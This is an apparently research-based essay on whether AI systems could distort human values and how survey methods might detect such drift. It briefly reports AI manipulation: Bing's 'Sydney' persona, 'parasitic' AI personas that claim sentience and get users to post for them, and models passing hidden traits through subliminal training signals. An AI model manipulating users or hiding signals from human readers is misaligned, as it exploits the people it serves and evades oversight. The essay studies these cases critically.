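Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear the kind of selection that Hanson hopes for. They point out that ideas have always needed people to hold them, which loosely limited which ideas survived. Useful ideas often spread because they helped the people who held them, and very harmful ones tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined. If AI systems also create, choose and pass on ideas, an idea could succeed because it is easy for machines to process and repeat, whatever its effect on people. Machines could also try out variants much faster than societies learn to resist the bad ones.

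Jan Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* illustrates the old limit on harmful beliefs with a disaster in southern Africa. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman, Nongqawuse, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief died out with the communities it had destroyed. Kulveit compares this to a disease that kills its hosts too quickly to spread. A disease that spreads mainly in another species doesn't have this limit, because it can keep spreading no matter how many people it kills.

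As a rough calculation, suppose each believer in an idea would normally convince two others, but the idea harms believers in ways that make them less able to spread it. If it reduces that ability by more than half, each believer convinces fewer than one person and the idea dies out. Now suppose that AI systems repeat what believers have posted, and that this adds an average of half a convert per believer. The idea can then survive even if it reduces believers' ability to spread it by up to three quarters. If AI systems add more than one convert per believer, the idea will keep spreading however much it harms believers.

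So AI could gradually raise the limit on harm long before removing that limit. But a higher limit doesn't give harmful ideas any advantage over harmless ones. One critic of the essay notes that most ideas don't need Xhosa minds to spread, yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Another reader replies that we should expect indifference, not hostility. The more plausible danger Kulveit raises is an idea that persuades people to spend money and effort on spreading it through AI. The harm would then help the idea spread, as it does when a sect takes its members' savings to pay for recruitment.

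Another objection in the same discussion is that people already spend their resources badly. If an AI talks them into a foolish cause but they can still vote and own property, that may be a worse version of an old problem rather than a new kind of catastrophe. Kulveit replies that votes and property don't help people whose preferences have changed, since the Xhosa, for example, would have voted to kill the cattle.

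### What evidence is there?

The best-documented examples are odd and mostly harmless. In May 2024, Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, an idea from an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. According to Kulveit's essay, a journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when they recommended an eighth of a cup of glue. People helped spread the idea, but few would have kept the recipe because they liked it.

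In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality called "Sydney". Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers reported them, and the text became training data. Kulveit and colleagues report that later models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. They see this as an early example of a pattern that survives because machines reproduce it easily. Companies now usually modify their models to prevent this, which is evidence that people still have control.

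Some experimental evidence suggests that machines select differently from people. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models compared descriptions of products and scientific papers, some written by people and some by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and mostly preferred the AI-written ones. A later reanalysis, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found that the models shared this taste, with no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. A shared taste matters more for culture because it would push in one direction wherever AI systems choose what people read, whereas preferences for each model's own text might partly cancel out. But the preference concerns how a text is written, and machine-written text can promote different values, such as solitude or company.

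Ideas might also pass between machines without appealing to people. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies ideas that propagate themselves among groups of AI agents. It cites *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a paper on how language models can transmit behavioural traits to one another through hidden signals in training data. Human readers can't filter out a trait they can't see in the text.

The cluster of "Spiral Personas" is the closest thing to a value that spreads through both machines and people. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez describes looking through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts to find out what such AI personas were getting people to do. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes people who post on behalf of AIs that claim to be sentient and preach a quasi-religious ideology about "The Spiral". A search for striking accounts can show that a phenomenon exists, but not how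 common it is or whether these people would otherwise have joined some other movement.

The word "parasitic" also implies that the users are worse off. A comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that they may believe they are helping fellow beings in distress, which would make their behavior misguided altruism. *Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison with parasites would predict. One reasonable test would be whether personas that ask users to post their messages become more common than equally appealing personas that don't.

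Sahoo claims that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and eroded trust on a large scale. The feed experiments found small effects, which are much weaker evidence than that claim needs. None of the examples above shows that a lasting value has become more common among people because machines transmit it easily. They do show that machines select some kinds of content more often than others and that some patterns persist in machines, which are two of the conditions for a value to spread that way.

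### When preventing change is the distortion

Ammann also warns against responding to these dangers by holding values where they are. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that people should leave room to change their minds because they have so often been wrong about what is right. If every family in 1750 had owned an AI that faithfully repeated the family's values, abolitionists would have had far more trouble persuading anybody that slavery was wrong.

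An AI can prevent change without openly resisting it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how a simple measure can crowd out the richer value behind it, as when a student works for grades and stops noticing what makes her curious. An assistant that suggests friends, books and hobbies based on its user's known preferences could have a similar effect. It would serve the solitary man well by his present standards, but he might never meet the person who would have made him want company.

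Rules against distortion carry the same risk. Sahoo proposes permanent citizens' assemblies, with guaranteed seats for minority cultures and binding authority over how companies deploy AI in cultural life. New kinds of cultural AI would need permission before release. People at risk of losing their culture would have a say before that happened. But an assembly can protect only the values its members already recognise, and in a slaveholding society they might have refused to approve a tutor that argued for abolition. Regular meetings and changes of membership would reduce that danger but not remove it.

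Slowing a change is easier to justify when people can resume it later, but the delay still harms people. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 but didn't pass the law abolishing slavery in most of its empire until 1833. Abolition came too late for enslaved people who were born and died on plantations between those years.

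## How drift in values could be measured and traced to AI

To judge whether AI has distorted people's values, researchers first have to show that the values changed and that AI caused the change. Suppose a survey in 2036 finds that 68% of adults think young people should choose their own careers even if their elders object, up from 60% ten years earlier. The rise may reflect a change in people's values or only in how they read the question. It may be fast or slow by past standards, and chance might account for some of it. The hardest part would be finding out whether AI was the cause.

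### Does the question still mean the same thing?

A survey question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups and years, but many questions lack it. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of how proud people in five countries were of their social security system. Many Mexicans took "social security" to mean safety from violence, Americans mostly thought of retirement benefits, and Spaniards thought of health care. People's understanding of a question can also change over time. If parents in 2036 take "independence" in a child to mean managing without a chatbot, more of them may choose it even though they care no more about autonomy than parents did in 2022.

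To compare a value across countries or years, researchers usually measure it with several questions and test three increasingly strict conditions. Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in every group. Metric invariance means that each question also tracks the value equally strongly in every group, so researchers can compare how the value relates to other things, such as age. To compare averages, they need scalar invariance, which means that two people who hold the value equally strongly will on average give the same answer, whatever their country or year.

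Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, applied these tests to universalism, one of Schwartz's ten values, which covers equality, tolerance and care for nature. They used answers from 173,071 people in 15 European countries over six survey rounds between 2002 and 2012, which gave 90 combinations of country and round. They could compare averages for only 37 of the 90 under the usual test, which requires questions to work identically everywhere, and for 73 under a newer test that tolerates small differences.

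*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) argues that such failures matter less than they seem to, because many result from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends rather than from differences in how people understand the questions. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues) replies that several of the paper's key arguments are wrong. The dispute is mostly about comparisons between countries. Drift within one country is probably easier to measure, since Zercher and colleagues cite earlier work, covering only three survey rounds, in which averages were comparable over time within countries but not between them.

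When a question has shifted, researchers can sometimes still salvage part of the result. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a method that splits a change in the average answer into three parts:

change in answers = recalibration + reprioritisation + true change

Recalibration means that people use the answer scale differently, and reprioritisation means that the question has become more or less central to the value. Suppose the average answer to a question about honouring elders falls from 3.80 to 3.34. The method models the average answer as a starting point plus a loading (how closely the question tracks the value) multiplied by the average strength of the value. If the starting point fell from 3.0 to 2.8, the loading from 0.8 to 0.6 and the strength of the value from 1.0 to 0.9, recalibration accounts for 0.20 of the fall, reprioritisation for 0.18 and true change for only 0.08. Reporting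 the full fall of 0.46 as a change in the value would exaggerate the decline nearly sixfold. To use the method, researchers need at least one question whose meaning has definitely stayed the same.

A change in how people take the survey can also look like drift. In the experiments that Leitgöb and colleagues review, answers given to an interviewer were not comparable with answers people filled in themselves, although two non-experimental studies found them comparable. Survey organisations have been moving respondents online to save money. If a country's survey switched from interviewers to the web at about the time its teenagers took up chatbots, the effect of the switch could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

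### What an average can hide

Even when a survey question stays the same, researchers who look only at the average answer can miss changes in individuals' values. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. The average importance of conformity hardly changed in any generation, but the correlation between people's conformity scores at the start and end was only 0.43. Much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 is noise, because the correlation was just 0.51 after one year. The further fall suggests that some people came to care more about conformity and others less. An AI that agrees with its users could cause similar changes that the average would not show.

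The spread of values needs its own measure, and researchers have to specify whose spread they mean. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed 40 World Values Survey questions that 406,185 people in 76 countries answered between 1981 and 2022. Countries' averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, although neighbouring countries became more alike. Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, rising in some and falling in others. AI could likewise make people more similar at one of these levels but not at the others.

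The links between values can change while the average and spread of each value stay the same. In a hypothetical town, half the people prize obedience, and the same half prize religious faith. A generation later, half the town still prizes obedience and half still prizes faith, but only half of the religious people prize obedience. A researcher who tracked the two values separately would find no change. Language models sometimes combine views that few people hold together, so children who learn from them might well show this kind of change first.

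### How fast values were already changing

Jackson and Medvedev provide a baseline from before most people had used a chatbot. The spread between countries' averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. For example, between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who thought obedience an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

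This divergence had already slowed. On the seven questions where countries moved apart most, the spread levelled off after the fifth of the survey's seven waves. If the next wave shows that countries have stopped growing apart, that alone won't show that AI made the world more uniform, because the same thing could have happened without it.

Values in individual countries can change quickly without AI. The share of people in Hong Kong who thought responsibility an important quality in a child rose from 19% to 52% between 2000 and 2021, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. Downey's *Sexual morality* reports that American opposition to same-sex relations fell about as fast, by almost 50 points in 30 years, although it has risen a little since 2020. Disapproval of extramarital sex has barely moved in half a century. Most American attitudes are reasonably stable, and Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*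 counts views on gay rights among a few outliers. The hypothetical eight-point rise in support for choosing one's own career, at 0.8 points a year, would be quick but well within the rates of change seen before chatbots.

### New people or changed minds?

A population's values can change because younger people replace older ones or because people change their minds. Suppose a fifth of the adults in the career survey died between 2026 and 2036 and young adults took their place. If support among the young adults is 30 points higher than it was among those who died, replacement adds 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to overall support. The other two points of the eight-point rise come from the remaining four-fifths, whose support must have grown by 2.5 points, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

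Real surveys often show a similar balance. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* examined eight questions from a long-running American survey and found that demographic turnover mattered more than changed minds on all but two, gay marriage and the legalisation of marijuana. In *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) studied 56 questions in eight countries. They compared a model that predicted people's answers from birth cohort alone with one that also let each cohort's views change over time. Cohort replacement explained more of the change on sensitive subjects than on others.

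One suggested reason that adults are slow to change their minds on sensitive subjects is that they seldom discuss them and so get few prompts to reconsider. Chatbots might change that, because a man who would never talk about assisted dying with his brother can talk about it with a chatbot. If adults began to change their minds faster on these subjects in particular, and the change occurred mostly among those who had discussed them with a chatbot, it would be an early sign of AI influence.

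The arithmetic of replacement doesn't by itself show what caused the change. The six points would include any effect of AI on people who grew up with it, and the two points would include everything else that happened to adults in those ten years. Age adds another difficulty, which *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* calls the identification problem. A person's age is the survey year minus the birth year. Suppose people become one point more deferential with each year of age. Surveys would look exactly the same if age had no effect, but society became one point more deferential every year and each new birth cohort started one point lower than the last. More data of the same kind can't separate these explanations, so researchers have to assume something about the effect of age, survey year or birth year, for instance that age makes little difference after 30.

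How much change a study finds in adults also depends on how long it follows them. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, retested the four-year American panels from their earlier study with a new method. A model of settled views fitted better than a model of lasting change in 71% of 536 sets of answers, and the lasting-change model fitted better in 16%. Only three questions, about reading newspapers, owning a gun and going to bars, showed lasting change in every panel. The longer Dutch study found more change, mainly among Millennials, who came to care more about security and less about stimulation. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, which covers 11 years, likewise found that values shifted before people reached their fifties and then mostly settled.

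### Could chance have done it?

To test whether a change is more than luck, researchers usually compare it with a null hypothesis of neutral copying, in which all change is random drift. They start from the initial share of supporters, simulate many rounds of copying, add the sampling error of a real survey, and count how often the simulated change is at least as large as the observed one.

Whether chance could explain the rise from 60% to 68% depends on the effective size of the population, which is small if most people learn from the same few sources. With one round of copying, 2,000 people in each survey and an effective size of a million, random copying typically shifts the share by about 0.05 points and sampling error by about 1.5, so chance would practically never produce an eight-point change. With an effective size of 100, copying alone typically shifts the share by 4.9 points, and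 a change of eight or more would occur about one time in eight. Nobody knows the effective size of a country where most people consult a few chatbots, so the test could either rule out chance or fail to.

Having few surveys also makes AI's influence harder to detect. Suppose values take a random step between surveys, and AI adds a steady push in one direction. With three surveys, and so two steps, the push must be about twice the size of a typical random step for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With seven surveys, it must still be slightly larger than a typical step. A push half the size of a typical step would take 32 steps to detect, or 160 years of surveys held every five years. These figures understate the difficulty because they assume that researchers know how large the random steps are.

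A few survey waves are often not enough to establish how a country's values are changing. Daryani and colleagues studied 40 countries, most of which had only three waves of data. They resampled the respondents in each wave to see whether each country's path was clear enough to classify as steady, reversing or nearly still. For 20 of the countries, including the United States and China, the path was too ambiguous to classify.

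Comparing many places is a better way to rule out chance. If ten isolated communities with no reason to favour either direction all moved the same way, the odds of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 500. But communities that use the same AI are not isolated, because its errors push them all the same way. If they all moved together, that would rule out random copying among people as the explanation, but the direction of the AI's errors could still be due to chance.

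### Was it AI?

The cleanest way to measure whether AI changes people's values is to give some people access to it at random and compare them with the rest. But the comparison group can now get AI elsewhere. If 90% of the teenagers who receive a free assistant use one, and so do 60% of the others, the difference between the groups will be only 30% of the full effect, and researchers will need 11 times as many teenagers to detect it. The teenagers also talk to one another, which shrinks the difference further. It makes more sense to assign different assistants at random than to try to keep anyone away from AI. Comparing two assistants with different leanings can show whether young people move towards the one they use, but not what AI does to people in general.

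The next best method is to compare places that adopt a change at different times, as Cantoni and colleagues did with the Chinese politics textbook. Researchers could use this method to study the school AI bans in New York and Los Angeles. If support for independence rose by five points among students in cities without a ban and by three in a city with one, the ban would seem to have prevented two points of change. This holds only if support would have risen equally in all the cities without a ban, and students' values in districts that ban AI may already have been changing differently. Several years of surveys from before the ban would help to check that. Because only Los Angeles's ban covers high schools, researchers could also compare high school students in the two cities. If they found no effect, they would still know little about the effects of AI use at home.

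A panel study can log people's AI use at home, which is more reliable than asking them to remember it. But people choose how much to use AI, and they may choose because of values that are already changing. For example, a girl who is quietly losing patience with her family's expectations might start asking a chatbot about moving out, then tell a survey a year later that independence matters more to her than it did. Her survey answers would change after she started using the chatbot, even though her values had begun to change before. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying model updates, because users don't choose when a chatbot's answers shift.

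Comparing parents with their children comes closest to measuring transmission itself. If AI replaces some of parents' influence on values, the children who use it most should resemble their parents less. But this comparison is confounded because parents and children share genes, and parents help decide which AI a child uses and how often. Comparing siblings who grew up before and after chatbots would remove some of the family's influence, although siblings also differ in age and birth order.

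Measurement noise is a serious problem for such studies. In the Dutch panel, the average correlation between two consecutive measurements of the same value was 0.53. If that reflects the noise in each person's score, a true parent-child correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.27, and one of 0.4 as about 0.21. To reliably detect the difference between these two observed correlations, researchers would need more than 5,000 parent-child pairs among heavy users and as many among light users, which few existing family studies have.

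### How big a study would have to be

If AI shifted a value by 0.01 standard deviations a year, that would be more than half as fast as the rise in British support for teaching children imagination between 1990 and 2022. That support rose by about 0.018 standard deviations a year, assuming the underlying strength of the value follows a bell curve.

Two surveys of 2,000 people each would have to be nine years apart to detect a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a year. The standard error of the difference between their averages is √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000), or 0.032 standard deviations. An 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance threshold requires a change of about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.09 standard deviations. The table compares this design with others, assuming that one person's answers at two times correlate at 0.5.

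| Design | Smallest change it would usually detect | Years needed at 0.01 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate samples of 2,000 | 0.089 | 9 |
| The same 2,000 people twice | 0.063 | 6 |
| AI users and non-users, new samples of 2,000 each both times | 0.125 | 13 |
| AI users and non-users, the same 10,000 of each both times | 0.040 | 4 |

The first two designs detect change from any cause. Over nine years, the British trend would add 0.16 to the 0.09 caused by AI, and neither design could separate the two effects. The last two designs can, provided users and non-users would otherwise have changed equally. Eight yearly surveys of 2,000 people would only shorten the time needed to detect the trend from nine years to seven.

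### Forecasts and fake respondents

Language models might offer a shortcut by predicting how values would have changed without AI. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained models on how 28 demographic groups in China and 23 in the United States had answered the World Values Survey in two successive waves. The models then predicted each group's most common answer in the next wave from its previous answer and some major news events. The best models scored about 80 out of 100 on questions they had trained on, compared with 50 to 60 for the same models without the training, the earlier answers or the events.

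That result is less impressive than it sounds. The scoring considers only each group's most common answer, so a drop in support for a view from 90% to 55% counts as no change, while a drop from 51% to 49% counts as a complete reversal. Pi and colleagues compare their method with versions that lack the events or the earlier answers, but not with the obvious baseline, a forecast that every group will repeat its last answer. The answers being predicted also date from 2017 and 2018, well before the models came out, so the models' training text may have included them. Adding randomly chosen events could make the forecasts much worse. For the Chinese groups, one model scored 67 with no events and 50 with three random ones.

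A forecast would have to be very accurate to isolate the effect of AI. The models that Daryani and colleagues tested missed countries' real positions by at least 0.15 units on average, where a unit is roughly comparable to a standard deviation. If AI shifted values by 0.01 units a year, its effect would take fifteen years to reach 0.15 units. The models also tended to understate real change, so researchers might mistake the gap between a forecast and the actual outcome for the influence of AI. For now, extending each country's earlier trend is at least as good a starting point, and anyone can check the calculation.

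AI can also corrupt the surveys themselves when respondents let chatbots answer for them. Suppose 5% of the answers to an online survey come from chatbots whose position is one standard deviation from the public's. The average shifts by 0.05 standard deviations, as much as five years of real influence, even if nobody's values have changed. Researchers could easily mistake this for real influence, because the shift is in the direction they would expect if people were learning from AI. The spread of the answers hardly changes, so it wouldn't help them detect the error. If more respondents used chatbots each year, the survey would show a steady drift towards AI's values.

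Going back to interviewers would reduce this problem, but the results would no longer be comparable with earlier online surveys. A better solution is to randomly assign some respondents to interviewers in every round. If the gap between interviewed and online respondents' answers grows, and the online answers are moving towards those of popular chatbots, at least part of the apparent drift probably doesn't reflect a change in people's values.

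### A monitoring programme

A study that could answer the main question would survey 20,000 children and one parent of each every year, in several countries, starting when the children are 10 to 15. The European Social Survey measures Schwartz's ten values with 21 questions, three for universalism and two for each of the other nine. A third question for each of those nine would bring the total to 30, enough to test whether the questions for every value keep their meaning. Younger children would need simpler wording, and researchers would have to check whether answers at 11 and 16 are comparable. Each year, a few hundred respondents would also explain what they took certain questions to mean. Interviewers would survey a random fifth of the families in person.

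The programme would need a record of the AI systems as well as the people. Every month, researchers would ask the most popular assistants the same 30 questions, request advice on matters such as whether to take a job one's grandfather has chosen, and keep all the answers. Companies often replace their models, so researchers in 2036 will not be able to test how the 2027 version would have answered a twelve-year-old. Families who agreed would share logs of how long their children used each assistant and on what broad subjects, but not the conversations themselves.

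Half of the families, chosen at random, would get a free subscription to one existing AI assistant, and the other half would get one to an assistant with measurably different leanings. The researchers would explain the difference to parents and children, and nobody would have to use either assistant. This avoids secretly steering children's values, but it reduces statistical power. With 10,000 children in each group, the study could detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. If the assistants were half a standard deviation apart on a value and had a channel weight of 0.1, the groups should end up 0.05 standard deviations apart. If the assistants differed less, or if many children ignored the free one, the effect would be too small to detect.

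Before collecting the second year's answers, the researchers would use the monthly record to publish a prediction for each of the ten values. Without these predictions, they would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one false effect even if AI did nothing, assuming ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold. If one assistant scores 0.5 standard deviations higher than the other on self-direction and 0.2 lower on tradition, its users should move apart from the other group on both values, and two and a half times as far on self-direction as on tradition. A teenage fashion or an economic crisis would affect both groups and be unlikely to reproduce that pattern.

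Researchers could also use the same families to test whether parents lose influence as their children use AI more, and whether any shift lasts after a child changes assistants or stops using one. They should keep in touch with the children long after the subscriptions end. A girl who joins at ten in 2027 could have a ten-year-old of her own by 2057, and researchers could see only then whether she had passed on anything she learned from AI.
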